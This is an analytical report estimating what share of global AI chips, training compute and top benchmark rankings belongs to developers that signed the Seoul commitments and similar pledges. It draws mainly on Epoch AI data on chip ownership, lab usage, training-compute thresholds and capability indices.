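Network World gave the five companies' combined share as "more than 60%". A few days later, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and inflated the world total by about a million. The five companies' holdings are about 68% of the old total and 71% of the new one, both consistent with Network World's figure.

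The 71% includes Oracle, which has not signed the Seoul commitments, and leaves out xAI, which has, so it does not measure coverage. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI together owned about 13.8 million H100-equivalents, which puts nominal coverage by ownership at 69%. Some of the unlisted 13% may belong to other signatories, such as Samsung, Naver or G42, which could raise coverage to at most about 82%. The true figure is probably much nearer 69%, since Epoch thinks that smaller cloud companies own most of the Nvidia chips it cannot attribute to an owner.

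Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% and falling, with Huawei now supplying more of China's computing power than Nvidia, at least on paper. That share covers only chips that China made or legally imported. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusts that number up for undetected smuggling, and down for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the amount each sells, which gives a median of 700,000. Combined, the two methods give 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

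Smuggling hardly affects coverage on the Seoul list, because the world total already includes smuggled chips as Nvidia sales and only three Chinese developers have signed. Smuggling matters more for the Chinese alliance's list. Coverage by ownership on that list can't exceed Chinese companies' share of the world's chips, which is just over 5% without the smuggled chips and about 9% with them. Neither percentage includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, for example, is an Oracle cloud customer.

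### From electricity to chips

AI developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI has to estimate who uses them from indirect evidence. OpenAI has come closest to disclosing its total by publishing the electrical power of the data centres it uses. That power tripled from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) to 0.6 GW during 2024, then reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2025 figure to a number of chips in three steps.

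1. Epoch decides what the 1.9 GW refers to. It could be the power of the computing equipment alone or of whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch puts a 90% probability on the first reading. With allowances for rounding and error, the median for computing equipment is 1,950 megawatts.
2. It estimates which chips that power supplies. OpenAI mainly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch assumes that the chips it added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before.
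3. It divides the power by what each type of chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s.

The result of the second step depends heavily on the mix of chips. One megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it had only H100s, and 2.4 million if it had only GB200s. Epoch's estimated mix gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

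Epoch checked this result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, using the formula:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent per hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because its spending kept rising, its annual rate in December 2025 was well above the average for the year. Steady growth would put that rate at about $24 billion. Epoch's median estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), which at that rate would imply a price of about $1.70 an hour per H100-equivalent.

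The two methods agree to within 6%, which is encouraging because they use different evidence, but some of that agreement may be luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000, a difference of almost a third. Epoch prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, whereas estimating the December figure from a yearly bill requires further assumptions.

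### The other four labs

Anthropic has not published its capacity. Epoch relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. A competitor's estimate could be biased, so Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch's resulting estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

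Spending data fit this less well than they do for OpenAI. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, which has about 470,000 H100-equivalents, is firmer evidence. Anthropic also rents a lot of capacity elsewhere, so a total of around a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

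For Google DeepMind, the problem is to divide up a fleet that Epoch can measure fairly well. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch estimates 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That comes to 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Only the even split between cloud and everything else comes from Google. Epoch thinks DeepMind's overall share could be from a third to two-thirds.

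Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch estimates that the lab uses about half of Meta's running chips, based on analysts' estimates and some remarks on a podcast, and calls its range "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". The figure for xAI is much more certain because its owner, SpaceX, has disclosed a good deal about the two Colossus data centres in Memphis. These held about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips.

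| Lab | Median, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |
| Total of the medians | 6.15 million | |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the September announcement of these estimates, gives 615,000 for xAI instead of 635,000, a difference too small to affect coverage. The intervals matter more. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the total is roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million. Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends would give a wider range of 4.3 to 8.9 million, but it is very unlikely that every estimate is wrong in the same direction.

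### Coverage on the Seoul list

All five labs belong to companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so their combined share is also a first estimate of nominal coverage by use. The world total could be the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or only those running by then, which would be 16 million if chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two.

| World total | Used by the five labs | Coverage by use | Owned by signatories | Coverage by ownership |
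|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million (running, slow installation) | 6.15 million | 51% | 8.3 million | 69% |
| 16 million (running, faster installation) | 6.15 million | 38% | 11.0 million | 69% |
| 20 million (sold) | 6.15 million | 31% | 13.8 million | 69% |

Coverage by ownership stays at 69% because the table assumes that every owner installs chips at the same speed, so the signatories' total shrinks in the same proportion as the world's. Dividing the signatories' unreduced total of 13.8 million by the world's reduced total of 12 million would wrongly give 115%. In practice, the speeds differ a little. Epoch estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's are running, mainly because Google's fleet grew faster and more of it was new.

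For coverage by use, 31% is too low because it compares chips the labs were running with a total that includes chips not yet installed. The 51% figure is too high because its world total of 12 million assumes slow installation, while the medians for Google and Meta assume faster installation. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, only 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running. Using those figures lowers the five labs' total to about 5.7 million and coverage to 47%. This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI computing. The best single figure is 38%, with a range of 33% to 47% that reflects only the uncertainty about the labs.

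That 38% is a minimum for the Seoul list, because it covers only five of the twenty signatories. Epoch AI (2026) began with the largest American developers because it knew that part of the industry best. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the signatories not counted, also train their own models, but nobody outside the companies knows how many chips they use for this. If each used half a million H100-equivalents, coverage would rise by about 6 percentage points. Mistral, Cohere, Zhipu and the other smaller signatories would also raise it.

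Coverage by use fits the Seoul commitments better, because Microsoft's signature does not bind a bank that rents Microsoft's chips to train a model. The two measures can also give different results for the same chips. By September 2025, for example, Oracle had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI. These chips count as covered by use but not by ownership.

Neither figure measures how much computing went into any particular model. About half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to answering users' requests.

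### Cloud copies, recommender systems and rented data centres

Three kinds of computing are hard to assign to a developer. The first is the use of a lab's models through another company's cloud. Epoch's total for OpenAI excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not pay for them. Including them would add at most about 440,000 H100-equivalents and raise coverage by use from 38% to about 41%. Anthropic does pay for the chips Amazon and Google use to run its models for their customers, so Epoch already includes them in Anthropic's total. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

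How much AI the White House accord covers depends on whether the Microsoft chips are credited to Microsoft or to OpenAI, because OpenAI signed the accord and Microsoft did not. The case for crediting OpenAI has weakened, because OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns by running OpenAI's models since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026.

Recommender systems have a larger effect. By Epoch's median estimates, Meta used about 830,000 running H100-equivalents for purposes outside its AI lab, mostly recommending content and advertisements. Google used about 740,000 internally for work other than DeepMind's. Counting these chips as covered raises coverage to 48%, while removing them from the world total instead gives 43%. The 43% is probably too low, because other companies also run recommender systems and nobody has measured how many chips those systems use.

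Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The deal does not affect the figures for the end of 2025, when only xAI used the two sites, but it will affect the next set. Anyone who adds chips owned by xAI to chips used by Anthropic will then count Colossus 1 twice. Google, another Seoul signatory, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026. SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a start-up that is not a signatory, so those chips are covered when counted by owner but not when counted by user.

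### What uses the rest

If 16 million H100-equivalents were running and the five labs used 6.15 million, almost 10 million were used for something else. Epoch has not attempted a full breakdown of these, but its estimates account for some of them. Google and Meta together used about 1.6 million for other internal purposes, and Microsoft used up to 0.4 million to run its copies of OpenAI's models. Chinese companies owned a little under 2 million, including the smuggled chips, though some of these would not yet have been running. Tesla has reported about 120,000, mostly for developing self-driving cars.

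That leaves roughly 6 million. Epoch suggests that their users may include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and developers of AI for images, video, biology and robotics. The cloud companies rent chips to all of these groups. Governments outside the United States have also encouraged national projects. These accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and most of the buyers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Some of the capacity was probably idle, because Epoch counts the chips available to a company whether or not they are in use.

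Coverage depends more on who developed a model than on what the chips are doing. A chip in Amsterdam may be running a model for a Dutch insurer that was made by Meta, a committed developer, or it may be running one made by Moonshot, and chip data can't show which. The 38% therefore leaves out much of the use of open-weight models, whether or not their developers have signed.

### Why the leaders' share may rise

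OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch expects that share to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

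Figures from later in 2026 are mostly consistent with this. In November, Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. New capacity sold worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales for all of 2026 grow at that rate, the world total will rise about 2.7-fold during the year. If OpenAI's computing triples and Anthropic's quadruples in that time, their joint share would rise from 18% to about 23%.

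Spending is a less reliable guide to computing power in 2026 than it was in 2025 because prices have risen. Google is to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $4.50 an hour for each, which is more than two and a half times the price implied by Epoch's estimate for OpenAI a year earlier. If Anthropic has signed contracts on similar terms, a fourfold rise in its spending would buy much less than four times the computing power.

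Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, goes further than Epoch. He expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻. He expects the industry to add 30 GW of capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, and the two companies to be taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever gets the newest chips soon has most of the total computing power. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on the two companies getting half of all new chips, which Google, Meta and the cloud companies' other customers also want. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google, shipped TPUs worth about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third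 quarter of 2026, equal to two-fifths of the computing power Google owned at the start of the year.

The leaders also can't outgrow everyone else indefinitely, because once they use most of the world's chips, their computing can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Epoch estimates that the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that it could keep more than doubling unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. However, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading labs.

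If Epoch is right, coverage by use on the Seoul list will rise without any new signatures. If OpenAI and Anthropic doubled their combined share to 36% while the other three labs kept their present 20%, coverage would rise from 38% to 56%. Coverage by ownership could fall at the same time, because OpenAI gets many of its chips from Oracle and CoreWeave, and neither has signed.

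## Estimates of the compute used to train individual models

Chip counts show how much computing a company could do in total, but not how much it used to train any one model. The EU and California both use training compute to identify the models that need special rules. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it. According to the public estimates, Seoul signatories account for about 96% of the training compute recorded for the largest models up to mid-2025.

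In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high. The correction hardly changes the 96%, but it weakens any measure of coverage that counts only models above a fixed compute threshold.

### How to estimate a training run from outside

The most reliable method counts operations. To process one token, a model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works back through the same parameters to adjust them, which takes about four more. So:

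training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. With 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This version is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those count toward the estimate.

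The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% in large runs according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods. The guide's worked example is ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model whose training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations. By the same calculation, a 100-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 39,000 H100s at 30% utilization, 29,000 at 40% and 23,000 at 50%, so a wrong guess about utilization can substantially change the estimate.

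Recorded compute also depends on the number format used in training. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts both kinds equally. Two runs that keep the same chips busy for the same time can therefore differ twofold in recorded compute.

When a developer discloses neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from test results. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding known figures one at a time, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Llama 3.1-405B at 2.6 × 10^25, about a third too low. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, almost twice the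 true 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold.

The test-score method assumes that the undisclosed model uses compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. A developer with better algorithms gets a higher score from the same compute, so the method overestimates how much compute it used. Partly for this reason, Epoch gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

### Coverage in Epoch's list

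Epoch AI's full database covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. Epoch AI labels each record by its likely error. "Confident" records should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. These margins are wide for a single model, but they have less effect on the estimated share of compute covered by commitments, provided that the errors are not all among companies that signed or all among those that did not.

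Epoch has a separate public list of 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train. The most recent models are from about mid-2025. The list gives compute figures for 25 of the models, which add up to 1.24 × 10^27 operations.

| Developer | Models on the list | Without a figure | Recorded compute (10^25 operations) | Share | Seoul list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 49.0 | 39% | Yes |
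| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 28.6 | 23% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 14.5 | 12% | Yes |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7% | Yes |
| Google | 6 | 4 | 6.6 | 5% | Yes |
| Zhipu | 2 | 0 | 4.8 | 4% | Yes |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3% | Yes |
| ByteDance | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2% | No |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1% | Yes |
| Huawei | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1% | No |
| Aramco | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1% | No |

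Nominal coverage is 96% (119.5 ÷ 124.2) for the Seoul list and 88% for the White House accord. It is 7% for the Chinese alliance's list, if ByteDance counts through Volcano Engine.

The individual rows are less reliable than the total. xAI's 39% of the sum overstates its share of the world's frontier training. Grok-3 alone accounts for 37% of the sum, because Epoch could estimate its compute well from xAI's hardware and public statements but has no figure for the newest OpenAI and Google models on the list. Eight models have no figure: GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and the video model Sora from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3 from Google. Epoch included them because their performance and their makers' resources suggest training runs of this size. The figures for the other eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all outside estimates, so 19 closed models from these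 three companies have no disclosed figure.

These gaps hardly affect coverage, because all three companies signed at Seoul. If the eight missing models took 5 × 10^25 operations each, coverage would rise to 97%. Leaving out Grok-3 lowers it to 94%. Errors in the estimates for uncommitted developers matter more. If ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco each used three times as much compute as Epoch estimates, coverage would fall to 89%. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes took fewer than 10^25 operations, though it can't rule out that they took more. Even if all of them came from uncommitted developers and took exactly 10^25, coverage would be 82%.

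The bigger weakness is the age of the count. Developers have released several generations of models since mid-2025, and there is no comparable public count for 2026. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up Epoch's estimates by country, with data to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the recorded compute. That makes a large uncommitted developer in a third country unlikely, but country totals don't show whether Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot has gained on the Seoul signatories since 2025.

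### Who passes the thresholds

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. California's is 10^26, which New York's RAISE Act also uses.

Twelve developers on Epoch's list have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Nine of them signed the commitments at Seoul, so coverage is 75% by number of developers, compared with 96% by compute. Only two developers exceed 10^26 FLOP, xAI with Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Both signed, so coverage above California's threshold is 100%.

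That 100% is based on one good estimate and one poor one. Epoch calls the Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google are missing only because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used to train their latest models.

A high threshold also removes most of the developers that could lower coverage. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just under the EU threshold and would add less than 1% to the total if it were included. Yet Qwen models had 46% of the open-model downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Weighting by training compute gives Alibaba very little weight, which is misleading for almost any question except who builds the most powerful model.

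### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a post on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, and that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The totals include the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training.

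Neither of them gave a figure for any single model. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, revised his own in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and his numbers show how an outside estimate can go wrong. He had guessed that the Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. He now guesses 450 billion and 60. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula turns these into:

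- before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26
- after: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25

Two modest changes cut the estimate by a factor of four and moved the models from above California's threshold to below it, though the new estimate is still a guess. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, did take more than 10^26 operations to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, which is consistent with "most".

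The disclosure matters little for coverage by summed compute because it concerns 2026 releases, none of which is on Epoch's list. If Epoch's figures for the five older Claude models were also four times too high, correcting them would lower Anthropic's total from 28.6 to about 7.2 and coverage on the Seoul list from 96.2% to 95.4%. Dividing the OpenAI and Google figures by four as well would lower coverage to 94.6%. Coverage changes little because a signatory's compute counts in both the numerator and the denominator, and signatories already account for nearly all of the denominator.

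Coverage based on a threshold is much less stable. If 20 frontier models are released in a year, 16 by signatories of the Seoul commitments and 4 by other developers, true coverage is 80%. If only 4 of the signatories' models fall below the threshold, measured coverage is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. If the other developers' 4 models also fall below it, measured coverage is 12 ÷ 12, or 100%. The second case looks more realistic, since the largest training run on Epoch's list by a developer that hasn't signed is ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

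Applying the threshold to companies instead of models, as California's law does, covers more models, because all of a developer's models count once one of them qualifies. The smaller Claude models, for example, count if any larger one passes 10^26. But Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26, even with no limit on the speed of its research. The company test would then not cover that developer either.

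### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in capability. The best-known outside estimate of their speed comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and related that score C to training compute F:

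C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The difficulty is telling the two apart, because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

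e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure is a central estimate, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic improvements help small and large training runs equally, which the available data were insufficient to test.

Even the slower of those two rates soon undermines a fixed threshold. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

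| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

California's duties began in January 2026. At the sixfold rate, matching the weakest model the law covered then would take only about 1.9 × 10^25 operations by December, a fifth of the threshold. A company that kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would stay below the threshold, but after two years its models would be as capable as one that would have needed 3.2 × 10^27 operations at the start.

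Lowering the threshold brings the capable models back in but also includes many others. Epoch AI warned that because developers keep training with more compute, any threshold would have to either rise over time or cover a large number of models. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks made a similar complaint about a draft federal bill that sets the threshold at 10^25 and that he attributed to Anthropic. He argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, since many more companies can afford a run of that size than one of 10^26. For measuring coverage, though, including too many developers is a smaller problem than missing a frontier model, because a small start-up adds little to summed compute and the missed model can be the one that matters.

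### Why compute still shows who gets there first

Compute is still important, and Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, and the final training run uses only a small part of the total. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, the chips that Epoch thinks Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in two and a half days.

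Better algorithms don't remove the advantage of having more compute either, because the leaders can use them too. Suppose that everyone has the same algorithms and one developer has R times less compute for its largest run than the leader. If its budget stays fixed, it matches the leader's present model after:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln 6

The developer with the most compute has the lead, and efficiency gains determine how long it lasts. A developer with a tenth as much compute lags by about 15 months, and one with a hundredth as much lags by about two and a half years.

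The real lag may be longer, because companies keep many of their methods secret and some methods work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would then gain much less from the same published idea. Nesov similarly argues that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the newest methods are three times as efficient, a rival with those methods would still need 10^26 to equal it.

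Other commenters on LessWrong took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a secret project would need fewer chips than they had thought. The same reasoning limits how much assurance the 96% figure provides. ByteDance's largest run on Epoch's list used about one-eighteenth as much compute as Grok-3's, a lag of about 20 months at the sixfold rate. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, so by about October 2026 a developer outside the Seoul list could have matched it with a training run no larger than ByteDance's.

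## Capability tests and the gap between leading and following developers

Training compute is an indirect guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms are making it less reliable. Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, measure ability more directly. They can show how many of the best models come from committed developers and how long an uncommitted developer takes to catch up, but not what share of the world's AI capability belongs to committed developers.

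Seoul signatories made eight of the ten best models in one mid-2026 ranking and all ten in another. In April 2026, the best model from a developer on neither the Seoul list nor the Chinese one was about five months behind the leading developers. The rankings and the five-month estimate leave out models that companies use internally but have not released.

### How many tests become one score

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so comparisons over several years have to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Not every model has taken every test, so the index uses item response theory, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on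 test 2 link all three tests.

Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of the index, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the test's difficulty should score 88%, and one 20 points above it should score 98%. Beyond that, models should all score nearly the same, so the test is of little use for comparing them.

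Only the difference between C and D matters in this formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore had to choose where the scale starts, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Because the starting point is arbitrary, a model's share of the total score is meaningless. If those two were the only models, GPT-5 would have 150 ÷ 280, or 54%, of the total. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same test results would give GPT-5 63%.

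The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a plain weighted average for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores for Mistral Large 4, which average:

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) ÷ 4 = 26.05

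The official total is 26.0, and the small difference is due to rounding. This index does have a natural zero, but its scores depend on which tests the firm picks and how it weights them. Mistral's model would score 41 if the index covered only knowledge work and 13 if it covered only science. The grading also affects scores, which rose slightly in August 2026 after Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that mark the answers.

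### The committed share of the best models

A ranking needs only the order of the scores. The top-N measure takes the N best models and counts how many come from committed developers:

top-N coverage = (models from committed developers among the best N) ÷ N

The table applies this to three rankings. Epoch AI published ECI scores for models released up to May 2026. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the Artificial Analysis ranking of 7 June, which used an older version of the Intelligence Index. In the most recent ranking, from Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* (6 October), six different developers hold the first six places.

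| Ranking | Models counted | Seoul list | Seoul and Chinese lists together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, May 2026 | Top 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ECI, May 2026 | Top 20 | 90% | 95% |
| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | Top 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | Top 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Vals, October 2026 | Top 6 | 83% | 83% |

Coverage falls as N grows because Chinese developers that did not sign at Seoul mostly rank just below the leaders. In the June top ten, only Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max (sixth) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (ninth) came from developers outside the Seoul list. Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments, so counting those as well leaves only Xiaomi's model uncovered.

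The measure favours companies that release many versions of their models. OpenAI alone has five of the ECI's top ten. Counting each developer once removes this effect. Eight developers hold the first thirteen places in the June ranking, and five of them signed at Seoul, so coverage falls to 63%. On the two lists together, coverage is 88%.

Small changes in a ranking can also change the result a lot when N is small. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place, as Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow*. Moonshot is not on any list, so top-four coverage was at most 75%. Within about a week, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index and Kimi lost fourth place, although no company had signed anything in the meantime.

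N should depend on the risk. The top twenty is too large a group if only the three or four best models could help somebody build a biological weapon, and far too small if the relevant ability is ordinary phishing.

### How long uncommitted developers take to catch up

The time gap is more useful for the weakest-link risks, where one uncommitted developer can be enough. For any score s:

lag = (date an uncommitted developer first reaches s) − (date a committed developer first reached s)

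As of May 2026, the highest-scoring model in the ECI table from a developer outside the Seoul list was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April and scored 151.6. The first model from a Seoul signatory to score at least that much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. The lag is the same if the Seoul and Chinese lists are combined, since Moonshot is on neither.

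The choice of list made more difference a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, a little over three months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level. If the list counts Alibaba as committed, the first uncommitted model at about that level is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out almost seven months after o3.

These lags are less precise than they appear from the dates. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's ECI score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the lag is more than eight months, because GPT-5 reached the same level in August 2025. At the high end, Kimi was about level with the best released model. ECI scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.9 in a table covering models up to December 2025 and 150.9 in the later table.

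*How far behind are open models?* identifies a bias in measures of this kind. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky. This makes open models appear further behind than they are. The same bias would widen the measured gap between committed and uncommitted developers if testers ran more models from Seoul signatories.

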